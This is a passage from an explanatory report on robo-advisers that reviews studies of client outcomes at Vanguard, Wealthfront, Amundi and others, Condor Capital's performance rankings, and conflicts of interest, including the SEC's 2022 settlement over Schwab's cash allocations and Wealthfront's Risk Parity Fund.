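Vanguard's algorithm checks each hybrid account every quarter and rebalances it if the weights have drifted far enough from their targets. Rebalancing controls risk, but it can raise or lower returns. Suppose a $50,000 account holds 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds, and stocks fall by 20 percent while bonds stay flat throughout. If stocks then recover completely, an untouched account ends with $50,000, while an account that rebalanced after the fall by buying $2,400 of stocks ends with $50,600. If stocks instead fall by another 20 percent, the rebalanced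 account ends with $38,720 and the untouched one with $39,200.

### Vanguard's clients before and after

Rossi and Utkus had the largest set of before-and-after records. They followed 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard, joined its hybrid service between 2015 and 2017, and stayed at least six months. The clients' average age was 64, and the median client had about $408,000 at Vanguard.

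| Average across clients | One month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds | 46% | 81% |
| International funds | 11% | 31% |
| Annual cost of the funds held | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Clients' stock allocations also became more alike. A year before joining, the middle 80 percent of clients held from 25 to 100 percent of their portfolios in stocks. A year after joining, the range was 40 to 85 percent.

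Rossi and Utkus judged the new portfolios by their expected return and volatility, because actual returns over a few years depend mainly on the market. They calculated both for each client's portfolio after estimating how closely each holding had followed the world stock market since 1990. The average expected return above the safe rate fell slightly, from 3.22 to 3.03 percent a year, while volatility fell by more, from 9.29 to 7.82 percent. The average Sharpe ratio therefore rose by 16.1 percent, from 0.329 to 0.382.

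That figure is at the high end of their results. The average gain was about 11 percent when they compared each client's portfolio with the same client's earlier one, and about 7 percent when they also used the US stock market as the benchmark instead of the world market. The world benchmark probably favors a service that triples its clients' foreign holdings.

Most of the improvement went to people whose portfolios had been poor. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.314 at the 5th percentile, but only from 0.404 to 0.424 at the 95th. The best predictor of a client's gain was the share of their portfolio held in stocks beforehand, and people with a small share gained most.

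Costs reduce the gain considerably. Clients' fund costs fell by 0.13 percent a year, but the service charges an advisory fee of 0.30 percent, so their total cost rose from 0.23 to 0.40 percent. On the median account, that is about $690 more a year. Rossi and Utkus's expected returns leave out both fund costs and the advisory fee. After subtracting them from the average figures, return per unit of risk rises by less than 5 percent, compared with about 12 percent before costs. The fee also pays for financial planning and access to a human adviser. Clients spent about six hours less a year on their investments, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450.

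Clients chose whether and when to join, so Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal. They reasonably argue that this choice had little to do with the new portfolio weights, because the algorithm set those and clients had not seen it before signing up. The bigger doubt is that someone who has just decided to put their finances in order might have sold some expensive funds and invested their idle cash without help.

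### Clients with poor portfolios, and clients without

The Indian study shows more clearly how much the starting portfolio matters. Clients who held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number after using the tool. Their volatility fell, and their returns relative to the market improved. Clients who held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer. Their returns did not change, but they traded more and paid more in brokerage fees. Across all users, fees rose by about 15 percent.

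The tool also weakened some bad habits in both groups. For example, the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep ones that have lost, fell by about 30 percent. Some of it may have remained because clients could still place any trade they liked.

People might have turned to the tool because they already planned to change how they invested, so D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom the advisers called the same day but who did not pick up. In this comparison, the number of stocks and trading habits still changed, but volatility no longer fell.

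This comparison has a selection problem. Whether someone answers the phone on a given day may be close to random, but the first group leaves out everyone who answered and then declined to use the tool. It therefore includes only people persuaded by the sales pitch, while the comparison group also includes people who would not have been. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have avoided the problem, although it would have diluted the measured effect.

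At the German bank, Loos and colleagues studied 11,145 clients who joined the robo-adviser between 2014 and 2017. About 40 percent were already customers, so their earlier investments were on record. After joining, these clients increased their share of risky assets by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6 percent. Their share of index funds rose by 20.6 points, and the German share of their stock holdings fell by 10.1 points. They also traded more, but only their purchases increased, which might mean they were saving regularly.

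Loos and colleagues also compared people who had managed their own money with people who had used a human adviser at the same bank. The self-managed group increased their index-fund share by 21.2 points and the advised group by only 4.7. The difference was similar for concentration, a measure of how much of a portfolio sits in a few holdings. Most of the other studies compare robo-advisers with self-managed investing, but this result suggests that the benefits are much smaller for people who already have an adviser.

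The bank advertised the service in waves and assigned customers to the waves at random. Customers who joined after the bank contacted them changed their portfolios at least as much as those who joined unprompted. This is mild evidence that the service itself caused the changes. If people had joined because they had already changed their minds about investing, the unprompted joiners should have changed their portfolios most. But only the timing of the advertising was random, and customers still chose whether to respond.

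The bank also left about 7,000 randomly chosen customers out of an advertising campaign that reached 106,000. Loos and colleagues plan to use them as a true control group but had not done so by May 2024. They could estimate the average effect on people who joined because of the advertising by dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two groups by the difference in the share who joined. If the campaign raised that share by 4 percentage points, for example, they would divide by 0.04.

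The experiment may be too small to give a clear answer. A 9.5-point effect on 4 percent of customers would change the group average by less than 0.4 points. If individual customers' shares of risky assets differ from the average by about 30 points, chance would typically shift the average of 7,000 people by nearly 0.4 points too. Tracking changes in each person's portfolio would reduce the noise, perhaps enough to detect the effect.

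### What happened when Wealthfront lowered its minimum

On July 7, 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. This event was useful to Reher and Sokolinski because it changed who could join for reasons unrelated to any client's personal circumstances. They compared a middle group of clients, who had $1,000 to $42,000 in liquid assets, with an upper group who had more and could easily meet the old minimum.

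The middle group's share of clients roughly doubled after the cut, from about 15 to 31 percent. Before the cut, more than half of middle-group clients had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to start with less. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the cut raised the total number of clients by about 13 percent. The cut made no difference to people with less than $1,000, the poorest fifth of Americans.

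To find out what newcomers gained, Reher and Sokolinski used 1,913 outside portfolios that people had connected to Wealthfront's free advice tool. These were much worse than the portfolios of Vanguard's clients. The median one had only 8 percent in broad index funds, and most of the money was in individual stocks and actively managed funds. They estimate that Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return 2 percentage points higher than these outside portfolios, and 11 points less of the volatility that comes from holding too few investments.

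They then put these differences into a model of how people earn, save, spend and invest over a lifetime. In the model, the lower minimum was worth as much to the average new middle-group client as a 0.77 percent increase in yearly spending for life. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, that is about $310 a year. Clients over 55 gained more (1.68 percent) than those under 35 (0.58 percent), because many younger people would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum.

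The result depends heavily on the alternative. Reher and Sokolinski repeated the calculation for imaginary clients who would otherwise have held a single fund.

| What the client would otherwise have held | Gain from the lower minimum, as a share of lifetime spending |
|---|---|
| Own portfolio, like those in the data | 0.77% |
| US stock index fund | 0.72% |
| Vanguard target-date fund | 0.23% |
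| Fidelity target-date fund | 0.16% |

So a target-date fund would have provided most of the benefit. Reher and Sokolinski think the remaining gain comes from the adjustment for wealth, which target-date funds do not make. If so, a client who never updates their answers might not get that gain.

The stock index fund does surprisingly poorly for a well-diversified fund because bonds are worth a lot in the model. Without Wealthfront's extra bond exposure, the gain over people's own portfolios falls from 0.77 to 0.20 percent. Reher and Sokolinski based the return on bonds on data from 1960 to 2017, and falling interest rates pushed bond prices up for most of that period, from the early 1980s on. Using the longest available record is standard practice, but those returns may not continue.

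In *Discussion of “Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management”*, a conference presentation on an earlier draft of Reher and Sokolinski's paper, Reuter (2022) asked why households would know that a robo-adviser beats their own investing but not know that a target-date fund does too. He also noted that everyone in the data had heard of robo-advisers and was interested enough to sign up or share account details. The gain for an average household with similar savings might be quite different, since many people may distrust algorithms or overrate their own portfolios. Reher and Sokolinski agree that their sample is unusual. They think less sophisticated people would be less likely to join but would gain more if they did.

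Reuter was also puzzled that a median new deposit of $2,000, from people with about $18,000 in liquid assets, could raise welfare by the 2 percent reported in the draft. The published estimate is less than half that. Wealthfront charged most of these clients no advisory fee because their accounts were too small, so the gain would be smaller at a service that did charge them.

### French savings plans and the question of inequality

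In August 2017, the French asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-adviser for employee savings plans. It proposes a mix of the funds already available in the plan and emails clients when their holdings drift too far from the target. The client then decides whether to rebalance. By November 2018, employers had made the robo-adviser available to about 647,000 people. Around 190,000 of them began signing up, and 14,635 finished.

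*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) compared people who subscribed to a robo-adviser with people who began to sign up and then declined. The second group is a better comparison than the general public because they had also shown some interest. Subscribers increased their share of stocks by 3 percentage points, from an average of 22 percent, and their returns after fees rose by 2.6 percentage points a year.

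Larger stock holdings alone are unlikely to explain an increase of this size. If stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than safer assets, raising their share of the portfolio by 3 points should add only about 0.15 points a year. Bianchi and Brière attribute about half of the gain to better rebalancing. Subscribers tended to move back toward their targets after an alert, while people who had declined the service tended to trade in the opposite direction, perhaps because they were buying whatever had recently gone up.

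However, Bianchi and Brière calculate that fully automatic rebalancing would have earned subscribers only about 0.025 points a year more, even though they were less likely to follow the advice during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020. If ignoring some of the advice cost so little, it is odd that following the rest earned more than a point a year. Harmful trades by people without the service could explain both results, but so could differences between subscribers and the others that the study could not measure.

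To check whether the gain was due to luck, Bianchi and Brière estimated expected returns from each fund's exposure to broad market factors, and again found a gain of about 2.6 points. But they based these estimates on the factors' actual monthly returns, so an unusual period for markets could still have affected the result. When they assumed constant expected returns, the gain fell to between 0.5 and 1 point a year, which is probably a better guide to what a new client could expect.

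*Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies the same savings plans and finds that men, younger people and people with smaller accounts gained most. The service reduced the gap in returns between richer and poorer investors by 37 percent, and the gap between older and younger ones by 74 percent. It also created a gap between men and women, who had earned about the same before the service arrived. Afterward, men earned 0.48 points a year more.

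The software had no information about investors' gender. It based its recommendations on the investor's time horizon and on a risk index that combines tolerance for loss with financial knowledge. On average, it estimated a lower risk tolerance for women and so suggested they hold less in stocks. Women were also about half as likely as men to sign up when it proposed increasing their stock holdings.

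The gap in returns alone does not show that the service harmed women. If their answers were accurate, they got the safer portfolio they wanted. But questionnaire answers are an unreliable guide to what people want, and a small average difference in how men and women answer the same question would lead to a lasting difference in wealth. To detect this, an operator would have to compare results by gender, even though its software ignores gender.

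The data end in June 2021, after a strong rise in stock prices, so any service that moved people into stocks would have appeared to help them. The service mainly raised stock holdings among people who had few, adding 13.5 percentage points for those who started with none and 1.3 points for those who started with 22.5 percent. Part of the narrowing between rich and poor therefore came from taking more risk at a good time, and a market fall would probably have hit the same people harder than before.

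### Returns measured from outside

The advisory firm Condor Capital has tracked real accounts at many robo-advisers since 2015, so its results do not rely on the operators' records. It compares each account with a benchmark adjusted for the account's mix of assets. Its *3Q22 Robo Report* (2023) found that in the first nine months of 2022, the stocks in 58 robo-adviser accounts lost 25.8 percent on average and the bonds lost 13.1 percent. A client with 60 percent in stocks and the rest in bonds would have lost about 21 percent. Bonds usually cushion a fall in stocks, but rising interest rates pushed both down at once, and a broad US bond index lost 14.6 percent.

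On average, the accounts trailed their benchmarks by 0.13 points. An advisory fee of 0.25 percent a year would take about 0.19 points in nine months, so the typical robo-adviser roughly matched a similar mix of index funds, minus the fee. Since these services hold index funds, that is the expected result, and it means they neither protected their clients from the 2022 fall nor made it worse.

Returns differ widely between services over longer periods. Vanguard's *Understanding robo-advisor performance* (2023) puts most five-year returns at between 2 and 5 percent a year. At those rates, $10,000 would grow to between about $11,040 and $12,760 over five years. Some of the difference reflects different levels of risk, and much of the rest comes from particular bets that happened to pay off.

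Wealthfront had the best-performing account in 2022, but Condor Capital's *4Q22 Robo Report and Winter 2023 Robo Ranking* (2023) explains that the account dated from 2016 and still held an energy fund that Wealthfront had since dropped from its portfolios for new clients. Energy stocks rose 63 percent in 2022, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 18 percent. Someone who opened a Wealthfront account because of this result would not have got the portfolio that produced it.

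The leaders also change with the period. According to Condor Capital's *The Robo Report® Edition 39 Covering the First Quarter of 2026* (2026), Schwab led over one year because it held 49 percent in foreign stocks, while SoFi led over three years with a nearly opposite strategy, favoring large, fast-growing US companies. Over the five years to the end of 2025, Fidelity Go beat its benchmark by the most and Wealthfront came second, 0.80 percent ahead of its benchmark, according to Condor Capital's *The Robo Report® Edition 38 Covering the Fourth Quarter of 2025*. Both had large holdings of municipal bonds, which did better than corporate bonds over those years.

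These rankings have two other weaknesses. Condor usually holds one or two accounts at each service, so it measures one risk level and not what all of a service's clients earned. Services that close also drop out of the rankings. Condor tracked 58 accounts at 33 providers in mid-2022 and 34 accounts at 24 providers in early 2026. An eight-year ranking can only include services that lasted eight years.

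For a person who could manage a few index funds or a target-date fund alone, the outside evidence gives little reason to expect a higher return from a robo-adviser. At 5 percent growth, $50,000 becomes about $216,000 in 30 years, and an annual fee of 0.25 percent would reduce that by about $15,000. A target-date fund is less convenient for goals other than retirement, though. Morningstar's *Digital Advice in 2025* (2025) recommends a robo-adviser for goals such as a house deposit five to seven years away, since savers don't have to worry about the withdrawal rules of a workplace retirement plan, and notes that a robo-adviser offers more support than a fund.

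### Who supplied the data

All five client studies rely on records from the firm that ran the service. Some of the researchers also have ties to the firm they studied. Utkus worked in research at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there to get access to the data. Brière works at Amundi. They disclose these ties, and nothing in the papers suggests the firms influenced the results.

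Public data on robo-advisers are poor. Wealthfront's regulatory filings listed 61,000 clients at a time when Reher and Sokolinski could find only 9,702 people who had invested. The filings also counted people who had created a username but never deposited money.

Rossi and Utkus published a replication package so that other researchers can check their work, and the verification service cascad confirmed that Bianchi and Brière's 2024 results can be reproduced from their data and code. But reproducing results doesn't show whether the firms studied are typical. An operator whose clients did badly has less reason to open its records, and there is no comparable study of the services that J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs gave up. The published results may therefore be better than the industry's average.

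Records from one firm also leave out money that clients keep elsewhere. A client could move into a balanced portfolio at Vanguard and buy risky stocks through another broker. Rossi and Utkus tried to rule this out by using credit-agency estimates of wealth to pick out clients who seemed to keep most of their savings at Vanguard, and found almost the same improvement, 15.3 percent. But the estimates are rough. They come from averages for small postal areas, and for a tenth of clients the Vanguard account alone holds at least 2.4 times the client's estimated total financial wealth.

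## How the operator's revenue gets into the portfolio

An optimization program finds the best portfolio for the problem it is given. The operator decides which funds the program can use, what returns it should assume for them and what limits it must follow, and can make any of these choices with its own income in mind.

### Four sources of income

| Source of income | Who pays | Where it can affect the client's money |
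|---|---|---|
| Advisory fee | The client | Advice on how much money to bring to the service |
| Interest on client cash | Banks and their borrowers | The share of the portfolio in cash |
| In-house funds | The client, through the fund's annual charge | The list of funds and the return forecast for each |
| Payments from other firms | Fund companies, banks | The list of funds and the choice of bank |

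A percentage fee gives the operator little reason to prefer one mix of funds over another, because every dollar in the account brings in the same amount. It mainly rewards attracting deposits. At 0.25 percent, an extra 1 percent of growth on a $50,000 account earns the operator another $1.25 a year, while persuading the client to deposit another $5,000 earns it $12.50.

An operator earns more interest income when clients' portfolios hold more cash. If it owns a bank, it can deposit clients' uninvested cash there and lend it out. The bank pays clients a low rate and keeps the spread, which is the difference between that rate and what it earns on the loans. An operator without a bank can place the cash with other banks and keep part of the interest they pay.

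The operator earns a management fee on its in-house funds, so it has a reason to put them on the list or to forecast their returns optimistically. Overestimating a fund's return by one point can move all the stock money into it from a similar fund.

Payments from other firms can influence which funds are on the list before the program runs. In 2015, Wealthfront's chief executive, Adam Nash, accused Schwab of using funds "from issuers that pay Schwab to use them", according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront CEO accuses Schwab of deceiving investors with 'free' new robo*. Such payments are hard to study from outside. The investors' federation Better Finance found that the European platforms it surveyed disclosed no inducements, which could mean they received none or received some without reporting them.

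A service with no advisory fee can still earn several of these types of income. Schwab's service charged clients nothing for advice, but its bank lent out their cash, and Finance Magnates' *Competitors Take Aim at Charles Schwab's Intelligent Portfolio Robo Advisory Service* noted that Schwab also collected management fees on its own funds in the portfolios.

### How Schwab decided on the amount of cash

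Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, on March 9, 2015, with a $5,000 minimum and no advisory fees or commissions. Each portfolio contained exchange-traded funds and some cash. In its launch announcement, Schwab presented the cash as a way "to manage volatility and risk."

Raymond James analysts quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2015) had already written that Schwab stood to earn substantial revenue from the cash in clients' portfolios, and that the cash might easily reduce clients' returns by more than they saved in fees. According to Nash, Schwab was making more than $1.7 billion a year from net interest, almost three times its income from trading commissions.

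In June 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with three Schwab subsidiaries. According to the SEC's order, Schwab's management had set the cash in each portfolio at between 6 and 29.4 percent to reach a revenue target. The team that built the portfolios then optimized the rest around that fixed amount. In the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Gurbir Grewal, the agency's enforcement director, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

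A simple calculation shows how a revenue target can become a portfolio weight. Suppose an operator wants to earn 0.25 percent of client assets a year, and its bank earns 2 points more on deposits than it pays for them. It needs

cash share = revenue target ÷ spread = 0.25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 percent

If the spread falls to 1 point, the operator needs 25 percent of the portfolio in cash to earn the same amount. The calculation does not use the client's age, goals or risk tolerance. These figures are illustrative, not Schwab's. Schwab earned almost $46 million from its actual spread between March 2015 and November 2018.

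### What the cash cost clients

Cash drag is the return a client loses because part of the portfolio sits in cash. An estimate is the share in cash times the gap between what the cash earns and what the assets it displaced would have earned. With 12.5 percent in cash and a gap of 2 points, the drag is 0.25 percent a year. On a $50,000 account, that is $125 a year, the same as Betterment's or Wealthfront's fee on an account of that size. The client can look up the fee before signing up, but cash drag never appears as a charge.

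The table gives the yearly drag for Schwab's lowest and highest cash shares and for the example above. The last column shows the gap at which a free service with that much cash costs as much as one that charges 0.25 percent and holds no cash.

| Share in cash | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 4.2 points |
| 12.5% | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.63% | 2.0 points |
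| 29.4% | 0.29% | 0.59% | 1.47% | 0.9 points |

The free service was therefore a better deal for some clients than others. A client with 6 percent in cash was better off unless the assets it displaced returned over 4.2 percentage points more than the cash. A client with 29.4 percent in cash was worse off once that gap passed 0.9 points.

The main dispute in 2015 was over the right size for the gap. Nash calculated that a 25-year-old who earned $65,000 and saved a tenth of it could retire with over $138,000 less because of a 6 percent cash allocation. Over 40 years on a flat salary, the loss is roughly that large if the cash earns nothing and the savings would otherwise have grown at 7 percent a year. If the gap is 2 points, the loss is about $39,000.

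The Finance Buff's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios The True Cost of a Cash Drag* objected that Nash's figure holds only if the 6 percent would otherwise have gone into the same mix of stocks and bonds as the rest of the account. The criticism is fair, because swapping stocks for cash lowers risk as well as return, and a client may want that. The proper test is whether the portfolio with cash earns less than one without it at the same level of risk.

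The SEC found that, according to Schwab's own data, the cash in clients' portfolios would lower their returns under most market conditions while they took the same amount of risk.

### Why an audit of the optimizer would find nothing wrong

Suppose a cautious client with a γ of 6 can hold stocks, bonds and cash but cannot borrow. As in the earlier examples, stocks return 5 points more than cash, with a volatility of 16 percent. Bonds return 2 points more than cash, with a volatility of 5 percent, and move independently of stocks. The mean-variance program gives these portfolios, depending on the operator's inputs for cash.

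| | Program chooses the cash | Cash fixed at 12.5% | Cash fixed at 29.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 26.7% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| Bonds | 73.3% | 61.9% | 46.5% |
| Cash | 0% | 12.5% | 29.4% |
| Expected return above cash | 2.80% | 2.52% | 2.13% |
| Volatility | 5.6% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Yearly cost to the client, allowing for the lower risk | – | 0.12% | 0.32% |

Every column is the correct answer to the problem the operator posed. An auditor who reran the program with the same inputs would get exactly the same weights, and could confirm that each client got the portfolio that matched their score and that the software rebalanced on time.

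The cash constraint would not look suspicious, because operators have good reasons to impose limits, such as guarding against errors in the forecasts. To see its effect, an auditor would have to remove it, run the program again and compare the results. With the assumptions above, a portfolio with 12.5 percent in cash and enough extra stocks to bring volatility back to 5.6 percent would still earn 0.14 percentage points a year less than the one the program selects without the constraint.

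Even this test would show only that the constraint was costly. To learn whether management chose it to raise revenue, the auditor would have to ask who set the number and read the discussions behind it, which are unlikely to be in the software.

The arrangement can also give an operator a reason to bias its questionnaire. Yan and colleagues worried that operators who earn more from risky products might list the riskiest options first. An operator that earns money from cash, and allocates the most cash to cautious clients, gains instead by making people look more cautious than they are. The SEC did not accuse Schwab of this, but an examiner needs to know how an operator earns its money to judge which way its questionnaire is likely to be biased.

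### What Schwab told clients

Schwab's first brochure for the service disclosed its conflict of interest in deciding how much cash clients would hold. Two critical press articles appeared on February 18, 2015. One was probably RIABiz's *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis point fee*, which has the same date. Schwab rewrote the brochure within days. The service opened to the public less than three weeks after the articles, so its first clients signed up under the new wording.

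In the later disclosures, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and told clients that the service would seek optimal returns. It also advertised the service as having no hidden fees. The SEC found that these statements misled clients.

Schwab continued to disclose that its bank earned income from the cash. It left out that this income had determined the amount of cash, and that its own analyses showed the cash would usually lower returns. A careful client could read this disclosure and still reasonably believe that an investment team had chosen the amount for the client's benefit.

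Schwab agreed to pay $187 million for distribution to affected clients. About $52 million of this was repaid gains and interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. Schwab also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing. The SEC's case was about what Schwab had told clients, and the SEC did not order the company to hold less cash.

Below its statement on the settlement, Schwab included a newer disclosure that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", such as when riskier assets do better. This is much franker than the 2015 wording, although the SEC had found that Schwab's own data showed lower returns under *most* conditions.

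### The case for Schwab's service

Schwab settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company said it was proud of a product that lets investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding part of their money in cash. It added that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue" and that it had fixed the disclosure problems years earlier.

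Accepting lower interest on cash in place of a fee can be a good deal for the client. InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios* describes an analysis in which Schwab found its cash better in nearly all scenarios than a short-term government bond fund held through a service that charges a fee. The arithmetic supports this if the client should hold the cash anyway. Suppose 12.5 percent of the account should be in something very safe, and Schwab pays half a point less on it than a short-term bond fund would. The client loses 0.06 percent of the account a year and saves a 0.25 percent fee.

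The claim depends on the client needing that much cash, and some people do. In reply to critics, a Schwab spokesperson gave the example of a 43-year-old saving for a child's college costs who needs the money in a few years, and suggested that about 30 percent in cash was reasonable. The spokesperson called that the extreme end of the range and said most long-term investors would hold much less.

Cash also protects clients when stocks and bonds fall together. In the first nine months of 2022, when the bonds in Condor Capital's robo-adviser accounts lost 13.1 percent, a client with $6,250 in cash instead of bonds would have lost about $820 less. That is more than six years of fees on a $50,000 account at Betterment. One bad year for bonds does not justify the amount of cash Schwab chose, but it shows that the cash had some value to clients.

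The main weakness of the defense is that clients had no choice about the cash. Cullen Roche, the founder of an advisory firm in San Diego, told InvestmentNews in 2015 that he understood why Schwab wanted clients to hold cash, but that the company had created its own problem by not letting them remove it. Schwab could have offered a free version that required cash and another that charged a fee but didn't. Clients could then have compared the prices, and those who preferred the free version would have chosen it knowingly.

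### Wealthfront's own cash business

Wealthfront now earns most of its revenue from clients' cash, ten years after its chief executive attacked Schwab for doing the same. Cash management brought in 71 percent of Wealthfront's revenue in the year to January 2024 and 76 percent in the six months to July 2025, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2025), the prospectus for its stock market listing. At the end of July 2025, cash made up only about 52 percent of the assets on its platform.

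Wealthfront has no bank of its own. It spreads clients' deposits across partner banks, each of which pays a negotiated rate tied to a benchmark such as the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Wealthfront decides how much of this the client gets and keeps the rest. When clients open an account, it tells them that its share varies by bank and can be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent a year, or up to $200 on $10,000. This range is too wide to tell clients much, but the results Wealthfront (2026) published for shareholders give an average of 0.58 percent, or $58 on $10,000, for the quarter to April 2026.

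This business differs from Schwab's in two important ways. First, clients open the cash account themselves and can compare its interest rate with rates elsewhere. In December 2025, Wealthfront paid between 3.50 and 4.25 percent, and by its own count its rate had been among the five best of 16 competitors since late 2022. Second, clients can withdraw their cash, whereas Schwab's clients could get rid of theirs only by leaving the robo-adviser altogether. When the Federal Reserve cut rates to near zero in 2020, Wealthfront's cash balances fell from $8.3 billion in February 2020 to a low of $2.4 billion.

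Wealthfront still has a conflict of interest in any advice it gives about how much to keep in cash. Clients pay 0.25 percent or less on investment accounts, so moving $10,000 from cash to investments cuts Wealthfront's revenue on that money from about $58 a year to at most $25. Wealthfront provides free planning software and recommends products to clients based on their data, and these recommendations could easily favor cash without any change to the portfolios.

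So far, Wealthfront appears to have been encouraging clients to move money from cash into investments. In March 2026, it began paying an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on cash to clients who fund an investment account and deposit at least $1,000 of their pay each month. In the quarter to April 2026, clients withdrew a net $477 million from cash accounts and added just over $1 billion to investment accounts. The offer also benefits Wealthfront because regular pay deposits bring in new cash, but a firm that only wanted to keep money in cash would not require clients to fund an investment account to get the higher rate.

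The shift has reduced Wealthfront's revenue per dollar of assets. Revenue rose by 7 percent in that quarter while assets rose by 19 percent, a difference the company attributes to investments growing faster than higher-fee cash. In the next quarter, revenue rose by 1 percent and assets by 12 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*. Wealthfront also now has public shareholders. It sold shares at $14 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robo-Adviser Wealthfront, Backers Raise $484.6 Million in IPO* (2025), and was buying them back at an average of $8.66 a few months later. Its prospectus describes the company as making money "with, not from" its clients, and falling revenue per dollar will put pressure on that approach.

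### The Risk Parity Fund

Wealthfront had already put an in-house product into its managed portfolios once. In February 2018, it introduced the Wealthfront Risk Parity Fund, a mutual fund run by a wholly owned subsidiary. Risk parity means holding assets in proportions that make each contribute the same amount of risk. At the volatilities used above, 16 percent for stocks and 5 percent for bonds, a portfolio would hold about 24 percent in stocks and 76 percent in bonds.

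That mix carries too little risk to earn much, so a risk parity fund enlarges it by borrowing or by using contracts that have the same effect. Wealthfront's fund aimed for a volatility of 12 percent, which in the simple example would take about $0.53 of stocks and $1.70 of bonds for every dollar clients put in. A 10 percent fall in bonds would then cost the fund 17 percent of its value.

Wealthfront presented the fund as a cheaper version of a strategy that the hedge fund Bridgewater offered only to investors with at least $100 million. The fund charged 0.50 percent a year, the same as Bridgewater and less than half as much as a competing mutual fund. Wealthfront told clients that their average fund costs would rise by 0.08 percent of the account, which is consistent with moving 20 percent of an account into this fund from funds that cost 0.10 percent.

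The fund was for taxable accounts of at least $100,000. Wealthfront gave clients two weeks to opt out, then automatically moved up to 20 percent of each remaining account into the fund. For a $100,000 account, that meant up to $20,000 in the fund and, at 0.50 percent, up to $100 a year in fund charges, compared with $250 a year for advice on the whole account.

Clients quickly complained about the fee on social media, and within two months Wealthfront cut it to 0.25 percent. Andy Rachleff, then chief executive, said the company had expected clients to compare the fee with those of other risk parity funds, but they compared it with those of ordinary index funds. "In hindsight, we should have delivered it at 0.25% to begin with," he told Financial Planning (*Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash*). Clients could object to the fee because they could see it, whereas Schwab's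 clients had no comparable number, and the misleading disclosures there lasted more than three years.

Some of the fund's other costs were harder to see. It got much of its exposure through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the fund the return on an asset in exchange for interest. *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* (InvestmentNews, 2019) reported that filings showed the fund paying 0.55 to 0.65 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on its bond holdings, so clients were probably paying closer to 1 percent on a large part of the fund for some of 2018. Roche estimated the total cost at 0.5 to 2 percent. Clients bore the cost of the swap spread, but it went to other firms rather than to Wealthfront.

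Hauptman, of the Consumer Federation of America, objected to the arrangement itself. If Wealthfront wanted more revenue, he asked in InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy*, "why not just add it to their advisory fee?" A higher advisory fee would have been visible to every client and would have given Wealthfront no reason to favor one investment over another.

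The extra income was significant for a company of Wealthfront's size. In 2019 it managed a little over $10 billion, which would bring in roughly $25 million a year at 0.25 percent. The fund's $860 million would have added $4.3 million a year at the original fee and about $2.2 million at the lower one. That gave Wealthfront a motive to skew its forecasts in the fund's favor, but there is no evidence that it did. It may simply have believed in the strategy, which other firms were also selling.

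The fund lost more than 9 percent between late January and mid-May 2018. Zweig pointed out in *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own* that few people would keep putting money into a new investment after such a start, but Wealthfront's software did. Ordinary rebalancing also buys what has fallen, so the software was working as designed. But it could not answer the harder question of whether the fund should have been in the portfolio at all.

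The fund did well in 2019 but badly afterwards. *Wealthfront Risk Parity Fund*, a data page from December 2024, lists an average return of −3.7 percent a year over five years. At that rate, $20,000 would have shrunk to about $16,600. *You Won't Have WFRPX To Kick Around Anymore* (2024), a financial adviser's blog post, says the fund trailed a balanced index fund by a wide margin in every year except 2019. The post attributes this to the strategy, because borrowing to buy bonds was dangerous when interest rates were very low and a competing risk parity fund also did poorly. The losses are therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest. Clients would also have lost money in a similar fund from another company, but they would have been less likely to be placed in it by default.

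Wealthfront announced on November 4, 2024 that it was dropping the fund from its recommended portfolios. The fund then held about $1.3 billion and brought in around $3 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the company's revenue. Clients again did not need to do anything. According to Wealthfront's *Important Updates Regarding the Risk Parity Fund*, the company moved standard portfolios to a new mix without the fund. In customized portfolios, it replaced the fund with 60 percent US stocks, 20 percent US bonds and 20 percent emerging-market bonds, using Vanguard and iShares index funds. It finished liquidating the fund on January 16, 2025, and warned clients that the closure might affect their taxes.

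In early 2026, Wealthfront began rolling out another in-house fund, the Wealthfront Treasury Money Market Fund. An in-house fund is much less concerning when clients choose it themselves than when the software buys it for them, so it matters whether Wealthfront makes this one a default.

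## Tax-loss harvesting: automated work that clients cannot check

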